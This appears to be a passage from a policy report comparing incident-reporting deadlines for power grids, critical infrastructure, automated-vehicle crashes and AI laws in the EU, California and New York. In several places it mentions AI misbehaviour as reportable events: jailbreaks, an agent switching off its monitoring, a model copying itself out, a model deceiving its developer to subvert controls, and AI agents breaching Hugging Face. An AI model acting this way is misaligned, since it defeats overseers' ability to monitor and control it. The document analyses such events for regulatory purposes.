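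Some commenters feared that a wider duty would discourage voluntary reporting. Others, including NERC, preferred a standing request for data, which would be easier to change than a mandatory standard. FERC chose a standard because it could review the wording itself and had clear powers to audit and enforce compliance. It thought the extra burden reasonable because utilities already had to log failed attempts to gain access.

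### One hour for incidents, a day for attempts

The resulting standard, CIP-008-6, took effect on 1 January 2021. It kept the one-hour deadline for a Reportable Cyber Security Incident, a category that now includes a compromise of the electronic perimeter. A utility has until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. Both deadlines start when the utility determines that the incident or attempt occurred, so if it determines at 14:00 on Monday that someone tried to break in, it has until midnight at the end of Tuesday, or 34 hours, to report it.

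The first notice must contain three facts, to the extent known:

- the functional impact that the attack had or was meant to have
- the attack vector, meaning the route or method of attack
- the level of intrusion that the attacker achieved or attempted

A notice that gives one of these three facts and marks the other two as unknown complies with the standard. The utility must send any new or changed information about them within seven days of determining it. It never has to say who attacked it or why its defences failed.

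Utilities filed very few reports under the wider duty. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts two in 2021, eight in 2022 and three each in 2023 and 2024. All sixteen were about attempts, so no utility filed a report under the one-hour deadline in those four years. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) counts one report in 2025, the fewest in any year on record.

The three reports from 2024 show what utilities could say early. One utility reported 20 alerts about failed logins that used the same username from IP addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Another described two waves of password guessing, and the later one locked about 20 user accounts. In the third case, a foreign IP address scanned a utility's control network until the firewall blocked it. The search for the source of that scan was still under way when NERC filed its summary in March 2025. None of the attackers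 gained access to a control system.

The second utility covered both waves in one report, although they came about a month apart. The next-day deadline runs from when a utility determines that an event was an attempt. If the utility recognised the first wave as an attempt only after seeing the second, it could have met the deadline for both.

Sixteen attempts against the whole US grid in four years is an implausibly low count, since password guessing and scanning are routine on internet-facing systems. Some of the gap between reported and actual attempts may be harmless, because many attacks stop at outer defences that the standard doesn't cover, and the count excludes utilities' voluntary reports to the E-ISAC.

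A more important reason is probably that CIP-008-6 lets each utility write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. Broad criteria give a utility more deadlines to meet and more chances to violate the standard, so utilities have good reason to write narrow ones. NERC reviewed how the standard was working in 2021 and 2022, then began a project to set a minimum expectation for reporting attempts. The drafting team, appointed in July 2023, was still working on it in March 2025.

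The same thing could happen under an AI law that required companies to report "attempts" to misuse a model but let each company define the word. Providers see jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) all the time, so one provider might report thousands and another none. An authority couldn't tell from the totals which model was attacked more.

### CIRCIA: 72 hours for critical infrastructure

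The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would extend mandatory reporting to all sixteen sectors that the US government considers critical. Organisations would have to report a covered incident to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

"Reasonable belief" requires more than a first alert but less than a finished investigation. In its 2024 proposal, CISA allowed for some preliminary analysis and expected it to take hours rather than days. The ransom deadline is much easier to apply, because a company knows exactly when it paid.

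The main objection to the proposal is the number of organisations it would cover. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks puts that number at about 316,000 (Poireault, 2026, *US*). They include organisations in the sixteen sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, and some others, such as hospitals, whatever their size. If one in ten filed a single report a year, CISA would receive about 87 a day.

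Commenters warned that the proposed definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also objected that CISA would collect sensitive information from victims and had done little to align the rule with existing ones. CISA may struggle to read so many reports. In September 2026 it still had hundreds of critical vacancies, though it was close to filling them, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

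The complaint about overlapping rules is well founded. About 72,000 of the covered organisations are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense. RTO Insider's *Standards/Programs* notes that comments on the proposal also focused on its overlap with the grid standards. Utilities already send their CIP-008-6 reports to CISA, so without an exemption they could have to report the same incident to the agency twice. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

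Other parts of the proposal would make it less risky for companies to report early. The public couldn't obtain a report under freedom of information law, and the government couldn't use it as evidence in an enforcement action. Balonis points out that these protections don't cover the underlying incident or answers CISA obtains by subpoena. A company that doesn't report could face a subpoena and referral to the Justice Department. In the filing rule, the protections lower c, the cost of filing, and the subpoena power raises the expected penalty for not filing.

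Companies would also have to keep logs and other evidence about a reported incident for two years. That would help investigators who can't establish the cause quickly, provided the evidence still exists when the company notices the incident.

CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its final rule, and then a target of May 2026. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes meetings CISA held in June to hear more views from industry. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The draft was not public when Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, so it is unclear how far CISA has narrowed the scope.

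For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The questions about attackers' behaviour use categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. CISA hopes these shared categories will help it recognise when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign, much as drug regulators use shared medical terms to pool reports of side effects.

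Some other countries allow far less time than CIRCIA would. Since 2022, India has required organisations to report listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical information infrastructure to report the more serious incidents within one hour. Little evidence exists on how often organisations meet either deadline.

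### Why a few hours can be enough

The nuclear rule and CIP-008-6 both contain a one-hour deadline, but the NRC lists the events to report, while each utility defines for itself what counts as an attempt. This difference probably matters more than the number of hours. An AI law could likewise list events that a developer can recognise without knowing their cause, such as an agent switching off its monitoring or a copy of a model leaving the company's network. The EU AI Act's two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure is harder to apply when the cause is only suspected, because someone must first connect the disruption to an AI system.

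Short deadlines also depend on constant monitoring, and even nuclear plants don't monitor everything constantly. Operators may discover a fault in a standby pump only when they test the pump. If tests are 92 days apart and faults are equally likely to arise on any day, the average fault is 46 days old when operators find it. Testing twice as often would cut that delay by 23 days, while shortening the telephone deadline from eight hours to four would cut it by four hours. Operators detect a reactor shutdown within seconds, so the filing deadline accounts for almost all the delay before the NRC hears of it.

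The NRC also receives few enough calls for its staff to question each caller. Between September 2010 and 16 December 2013, it logged about 3,400 notices in 1,200 days, or nearly three a day, from nuclear plants and everyone else it regulates. The FDA's cancer office, by comparison, received about 70 expedited reports every working day. The NRC count comes from its log, which numbers entries in order. GE Hitachi's notice of September 2010 is number 46230, and the latest entry on 16 December 2013 is number 49639.

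Plants can retract a report without penalty, which encourages them to call when in doubt, but fear of being caught may matter just as much. The United States has only about a hundred power reactors, and an inspector on site would probably hear of an unplanned shutdown anyway. In the filing rule, q is therefore close to 1, whereas an AI company could keep many incidents to itself. A telephone line with a duty officer would be easier to provide for the few companies that train the most capable models than for the many thousands of organisations that deploy them.

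## Crashes of automated vehicles: one day, later five

Since the summer of 2021, companies that make or operate automated cars in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. This is probably the longest-running national system of mandatory incident reporting for a single widely deployed AI technology. Like a reactor shutdown, a crash is easy to recognise before anyone knows its cause. But most of these cars belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may learn of a crash weeks later or never.

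The duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106 companies. Individual drivers and dealers don't have to report.

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions.

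### Thirty seconds before impact

NHTSA's older early-warning rules required reports of deaths and injuries only four times a year, and only once somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). Under the 2021 order, a crash can be reportable without an alleged defect if the system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

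In June 2026 a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital. In its report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo gives the trip to hospital as the reason for filing. It is hard to see what Waymo's software could have done differently, but Waymo didn't have to consider that before reporting.

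Cause matters in one situation. If an automated car brakes suddenly and two other cars collide behind it without touching it, the crash is reportable only if the automated car contributed to it or somebody alleges that it did.

The deadline runs from "notice", which means information from any source and in any form, including news stories, complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. NHTSA argues in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that waiting for verification would delay reports the agency wants while the evidence is fresh. A company that lacks some of the information must submit what it has and explain why the rest is missing.

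A carmaker must also send an update if it receives materially new information about certain items, such as injuries or whether the system was in use. But it doesn't have to look for that information, according to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A first report with little information can therefore remain the only one, unless NHTSA asks for more. Drug companies, by contrast, have to seek the missing elements of a case.

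### From one day to five

At first, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of receiving notice of it and send an updated report on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). The first report was meant to let NHTSA follow up immediately, and the second to give the company more time to complete the same form (NHTSA, 2021). Two amendments have since relaxed the deadlines. Walters and Watkins (2023) summarise the first, which took effect in May 2023, in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

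| Crash | From 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| An airbag inflates, but none of the above | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above (automated driving) | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
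| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above (Level 2) | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | No report |
| Any other crash (automated driving) | Following month | Following month | Following month, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated car crashed alone or hit something |

The 2025 amendment also ended the monthly reports in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

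NHTSA gave several reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Some companies had said that the rush made inaccurate reports more likely. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the form.

The slow follow-up is a good reason for extending the deadline from one day to five, because the earlier deadline gains nothing if an official first looks at a report on day six. The direct contacts are a weaker reason, because companies choose which crashes to mention and may leave out the most embarrassing ones.

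In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected most to the end of required reporting for Level 2 crashes in which a car needs towing but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag inflates. This probably matters more than the four extra days allowed for other reports, because NHTSA may never hear of those crashes.

In May 2026, after receiving fourteen comments, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it was planning a permanent regulation. The current order was issued in April 2025 and lasts three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, had asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, to allow five business days instead of five calendar days, and to shorten the 30-second window to the five seconds used in a United Nations vehicle rule. The association said that first notices are often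 ambiguous, so a manufacturer has to keep checking whether a crash has become reportable.

NHTSA replied that companies can file early if the five-day deadline falls on a weekend. It defended the 30-second window, saying it allows for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 950 yards in 30 seconds and 160 yards in five. If a driver took control 12 seconds before a crash, wrongly believing that the car would still brake by itself, the crash would fall within NHTSA's window but outside the five-second one.

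### Makers that see their crashes and makers that don't

NHTSA estimates that it will receive about 9,100 first reports a year, or 25 a day: 3,704 on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving systems, of which 2,810 are due within five days. NHTSA says the Level 2 figure is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. Most reports take an analyst about 15 minutes to screen. If all of them did, screening would take about 2,300 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job, so NHTSA should be able to read everything it receives.

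The larger problem is the crashes that companies don't hear about. Automated driving systems usually have many sensors and good data links, so their operators can report crashes promptly and in detail. But while some manufacturers of Level 2 cars receive crash data almost at once, others depend on complaints. If the owner doesn't complain, or doesn't mention that the system was on, the manufacturer may never learn that the crash was reportable.

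Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports (2026) takes both cases from the investigators' report, which found that Ford was collecting data to evaluate its system but hadn't designed the programme to transmit crash data. With a one-day deadline, Ford would have reported the San Antonio crash about 15 days after it happened, and with a five-day deadline, about 19 days after. Automatic notification could have eliminated nearly all of the 14 days before Ford learned of the crash.

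Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that are technically able to receive crash data to be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that it covers information from any source, not only the car. That doesn't answer the objection, because a manufacturer that collects no crash data and receives no complaint still has no notice. The rule even gives manufacturers a reason to collect less data, since better data links mean more reports to file and a worse-looking crash record.

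Suppose makers A and B each have 200 reportable Level 2 crashes in a year. A's cars transmit crash data, and A learns of 95% of the crashes, while B relies on complaints and learns of 20%. A files 190 reports and B files 40, so A appears almost five times as dangerous. Even if B's cars crashed twice as often, B would file only 80 reports.

NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles each company has on the road or the miles they travel, and in 2026 it declined to start collecting mileage. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. Mileage would help compare two robotaxi fleets that both detect nearly every crash. It wouldn't correct the comparison between A and B, because dividing by miles doesn't account for the crashes B never detected.

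The published files have other problems. Companies have sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. Before 2025 a manufacturer, a software developer and an operator might each report the same crash, and NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, but a missing or wrong vehicle number can keep them from being matched.

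Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider investigating the cause would need these items most. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that an account of a crash on a public road should rarely be one. NHTSA also removes the day from every published date, so the public can spot a report that is months late but can't check whether a company met a five-day deadline.

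### Cruise: two reports without the dragging

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report, filed on 3 October, and its ten-day report. California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in writing only in a later report.

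Uncertainty about the cause doesn't explain the omission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the case for Cruise, found that the staff who met regulators on 3 October knew, or should have known, that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise could truthfully have written that day that the car had moved again after the impact and that the company was still investigating why. About five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software because the system had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over.

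The penalties came much later. California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, settled with Cruise for $112,500 in June 2024. In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to improve its reporting and accept closer oversight for at least two years. In November Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that deferred prosecution. The permit suspension hurt Cruise more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

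The 30-second rule worked well here. If the rule had covered only crashes caused by the automated system, Cruise could have argued that a human driver caused the collision and that it had nothing to report. Because Cruise had to file anyway, NHTSA had written statements that it could later compare with the video. But the ten-day update failed because Cruise could repeat its incomplete account. A question on the form about everything the vehicle did after the first impact would have made the omission harder to present as an oversight.

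### Tesla: reports filed months late

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. It had submitted many of the reports in a single batch and the rest one after another. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

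That September the agency sent Tesla a list of about 120 potentially late reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a revised version of the letter, shows that officials were looking into two possible faults. A component in some cars may have had trouble communicating with Tesla. Some data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes also hadn't identified them as intended, and the company had gone back to search the older data.

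If a car never transmitted the data, the deadline didn't start until Tesla had notice of the crash in some other way. If the data reached Tesla but its software failed to flag the crash, the deadline had arguably started already, because the order defines notice as information that a company has received. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash. The device maker BD raised a similar question when it found reportable events in its old service records.

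Automatic detection also means that one fault can hide many crashes, and until somebody notices the fault, the missing reports can be mistaken for safe driving. Complaints offer an independent check. In the first version of its letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash that it knew of from customers' claims but had not reported. In the October version, NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints that its own data doesn't support, and why it hadn't reported one crash that killed four people. According to a headline that NHTSA cited, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Even if the driver was drunk, the order would require Tesla to report the crash if its system had been in use in the 30 seconds before the crash.

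The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series. If NHTSA treated 120 late reports as one series, the penalty could reach that limit once each report was 42 days late. NHTSA appears not to have announced a finding or a penalty so far. Tesla sent its initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked the agency to keep the marked parts secret permanently, arguing that they would reveal to competitors how its cars transmit data and how it identifies incidents. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders won't be able to judge whether the explanation is sound.

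### What a rule based on proximity costs

When a rule requires reports regardless of cause, some will have little to do with the technology, such as Waymo's about the SUV in Scottsdale. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring many of the trivial ones, without asking companies to assess blame. A robotaxi company needn't report damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle ran into its car, but must report it if its car hit the other vehicle. Which vehicle hit the other is a rough guide to fault, but a company can usually tell from video within minutes.

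The rule also doesn't cover near misses. NHTSA declined to require reports of them because of the extra work, so a robotaxi can run a red light and narrowly miss a cyclist without triggering a report. The agency has to rely on complaints, news stories and its own investigations to learn of such events.

Proximity suits cars because a crash is a distinct event and logs can show whether the system was on. Many other AI systems are in use almost all the time. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to help prioritise 90% of its patients, and 300 patients die in a year. If use of the tool before a death were enough to require a report, the hospital would file about 270 reports, even if the tool had contributed to only three of the deaths. The rule would work better if files disappeared from a company's database and, an hour earlier, an AI agent had permission to delete them. The company could easily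 recognise the loss, check the access log to see whether the agent was active, and report both facts before it knew whether the agent or an employee had deleted the files.

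## AI laws in the EU, California and New York

A carmaker in the United States has to report a crash without first deciding whether its software caused it. Most AI laws require companies to consider cause, because they cover AI in hospitals, banks and offices, where people come to harm for many reasons unrelated to AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) as of July 2025. California followed that September and New York in December.

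The EU has two sets of incident-reporting rules, which secondary sources often mix up. Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency patients. A code of practice sets separate deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
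| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A likely causal link, or awareness of the incident | Immediately on finding the link, and within 2, 10 or 15 days of awareness | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Since August 2025 |
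| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

### Harm that an AI system causes indirectly

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

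- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because many high-risk systems only advise a person, who then decides. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. In one example, a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The incident can still be reportable even though the doctor contributed to the error. But the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. In the first week, a provider may be unable to tell whether a doctor relied on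 a wrong score or ignored a correct one, and therefore whether the exclusion applies.

For fundamental rights, the draft requires a report only if the infringement interferes with rights significantly and on a large scale. This threshold is hard to reconcile with another of the draft's examples of indirect harm, in which a credit-scoring system misjudges one person and a bank refuses them a loan. The threshold also delays awareness, because one applicant's rejection can't show that a recruitment system excludes people by ethnicity, and a provider may need results from many employers before it sees the pattern.

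A disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. Losing a substation that takes years to replace would qualify, and so would losing civil registers that nobody can reconstruct, but a blackout that engineers repair in three days probably wouldn't. The provider has two days to report, which is often too little time to know whether the damage is permanent. Under the draft, the provider should submit an initial report when this is unclear.

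The two-day deadline may apply less often than it seems to. Operators of critical infrastructure already report disruptions under other EU laws, including NIS2. The draft therefore limits AI Act reports to violations of fundamental rights for AI systems used to run digital infrastructure, traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity. According to another part of the draft, however, providers should also treat an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act.

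DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many terms in the definition as vague or undefined. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes a single failure of a single system with a single effect, while some of the gravest risks come from interactions between AI systems. The draft's causal test doesn't strictly exclude such cases. If two trading agents together wreck a company's accounts, and neither would have done so alone, both are causes. In practice, though, each provider sees only its own agent's logs and may conclude that its system worked as intended.

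### Immediately, or within fifteen days

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. This limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, even if it doesn't yet consider one likely.

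Suppose a provider learns on day 0 that a patient suffered a serious injury, and on day 4 finds from its logs that a link to its system is reasonably likely. It must report on day 4. If the logs had been inconclusive, it would still have had to report by day 15.

The limit seems meant to work that way, but its wording leaves a gap. The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident", and an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it. A provider could argue that it was aware of an injury but not of a serious incident, so its 15 days never began. On that reading, the outer limit would have almost no effect, since a provider that knows of the link already has to report immediately. The draft guidance does not define awareness. EU guidance on medical devices, from which the draft borrows its examples of serious harm to health, dates awareness from the day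 the first employee receives information about a potentially serious incident.

The deployer, such as a hospital or employer, is often the first to learn of an incident. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours and must also inform the authority. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. This is stricter than the GDPR, which sets no fixed number of hours for a processor to warn its customers.

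A provider may submit an incomplete initial report and complete it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report and no procedure for retracting a report, so a provider that later finds that its system did not cause the incident would presumably say so in the complete report. The authority has seven days from receiving the notification to take appropriate measures.

The provider must also start investigating without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data among the alterations to consider. The rule protects evidence and encourages early reporting, because a provider that wants to patch its system on day 4 has good reason to contact the authority that day.

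### When Article 73 takes effect

The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025 but did not publish a draft until that September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives 7 November as the deadline for comments. The final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so the Commission's positions on indirect causes and the 24-hour deadline for deployers are provisional.

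It is less clear when providers must start reporting. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' main obligations. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the most natural reading is that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so providers have nothing they must report before then. The Omnibus doesn't state this explicitly.

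The Act will cover a high-risk system launched before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to report an incident under Article 73.

The delay at least gives governments time to appoint someone to receive the reports. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its timeline, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more countries were awaiting final national decisions. Reports on some systems, including most that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, will go to the Commission's AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This will make causes easier to establish,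 because one office will supervise both the product and the model inside it.

### Two to fifteen days for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model may learn of an incident from a customer or a newspaper, or may never learn of it. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for companies that choose to sign it.

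| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In every tier, the deadline is counted from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". But a signatory only has to report if its model's involvement led to the harm, or if it establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. Read literally, the code can therefore set a deadline that passes before the duty to report arises. For example, a developer might learn on day 0 that its model was involved in a customer's fatal incident, but have no reason to suspect the model until day 20.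 Its report would be due on day 10, ten days before it had any duty to file. The developer can avoid this problem by filing by day 10 and saying that it doesn't know whether the model contributed.

The code and Article 73 are easy to confuse because both have limits of 2, 10 and 15 days. But only the code has a 5-day limit, and it lacks Article 73's 2-day limit for widespread infringements.

The initial report need not include a root cause, but the signatory must record which information it still lacks. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. A final report analyzing the root cause is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A year-long investigation thus produces a dozen or so updates, whereas under DORA a bank is expected to explain the root cause about a month after its intermediate report. The code's schedule better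 suits incidents whose causes take a long time to find, though a developer could keep an embarrassing case open and send updates that contain little information.

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that three of the code's measures on risk assessment refer to "near misses", a term absent from the AI Act. A signatory therefore has to take near misses into account when it reconsiders whether its model's risks are acceptable, but it needn't report each one. The code also suggests monitoring public forums, software repositories and social media for patterns of use, which could help developers detect incidents sooner.

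A company that hasn't signed still has to report "without undue delay", but both the company and the Commission have more room to argue about what that phrase means.

### California: fifteen days from discovery

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

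The report must contain only four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model

The developer doesn't have to name a cause, and it may amend the report if it learns more. But explaining why an incident "qualifies" requires some view of the cause, because the definition has causes built into it. It covers only these events:

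- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

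A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also arise in certain ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Only the entry on deception can apply before any harm has occurred, and it may be the hardest to judge within 15 days. A developer that finds its monitoring switched off has to decide whether the model deceived it, misread an instruction or hit a software fault, and whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the developer concludes that either deception or a materially higher risk is unlikely, it has nothing to report.

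SB 53 also would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft injured nobody. The EU code would require a report of the same theft within five days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cite the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to argue that developers should have stronger duties to share information. The reporting standard for the US power grid had the same weakness as SB 53 until regulators extended it to attacks that disrupted nothing.

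In California, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report, which is small next to their revenue. The state's narrow definition of an incident also lowers p in the filing rule p × q × F > c, because most strange events will clearly fall outside the definition. The small penalty and the lower p together make over-reporting unlikely.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same state mechanism, which can reveal incidents that developers miss or don't admit. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't count them yet. Anonymised annual summaries are due from January 2027.

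### New York: 72 hours from a determination

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a much shorter deadline. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought most of it close to California's law. According to her announcement, the amended act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of "determining that an incident occurred". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

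A determination can come much later than a reasonable belief. If a developer has strong evidence on day 5 but finishes its inquiry on day 25, a three-day deadline falls on day 8 if it runs from reasonable belief, but on day 28 if it runs from a determination. A determination is a judgment trigger like the SEC's, though US securities rules at least require companies to reach their decision without unreasonable delay. New York's office could discourage slow inquiries by asking developers to state when they first suspected an incident.

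### Preemption in Washington and plans in Australia

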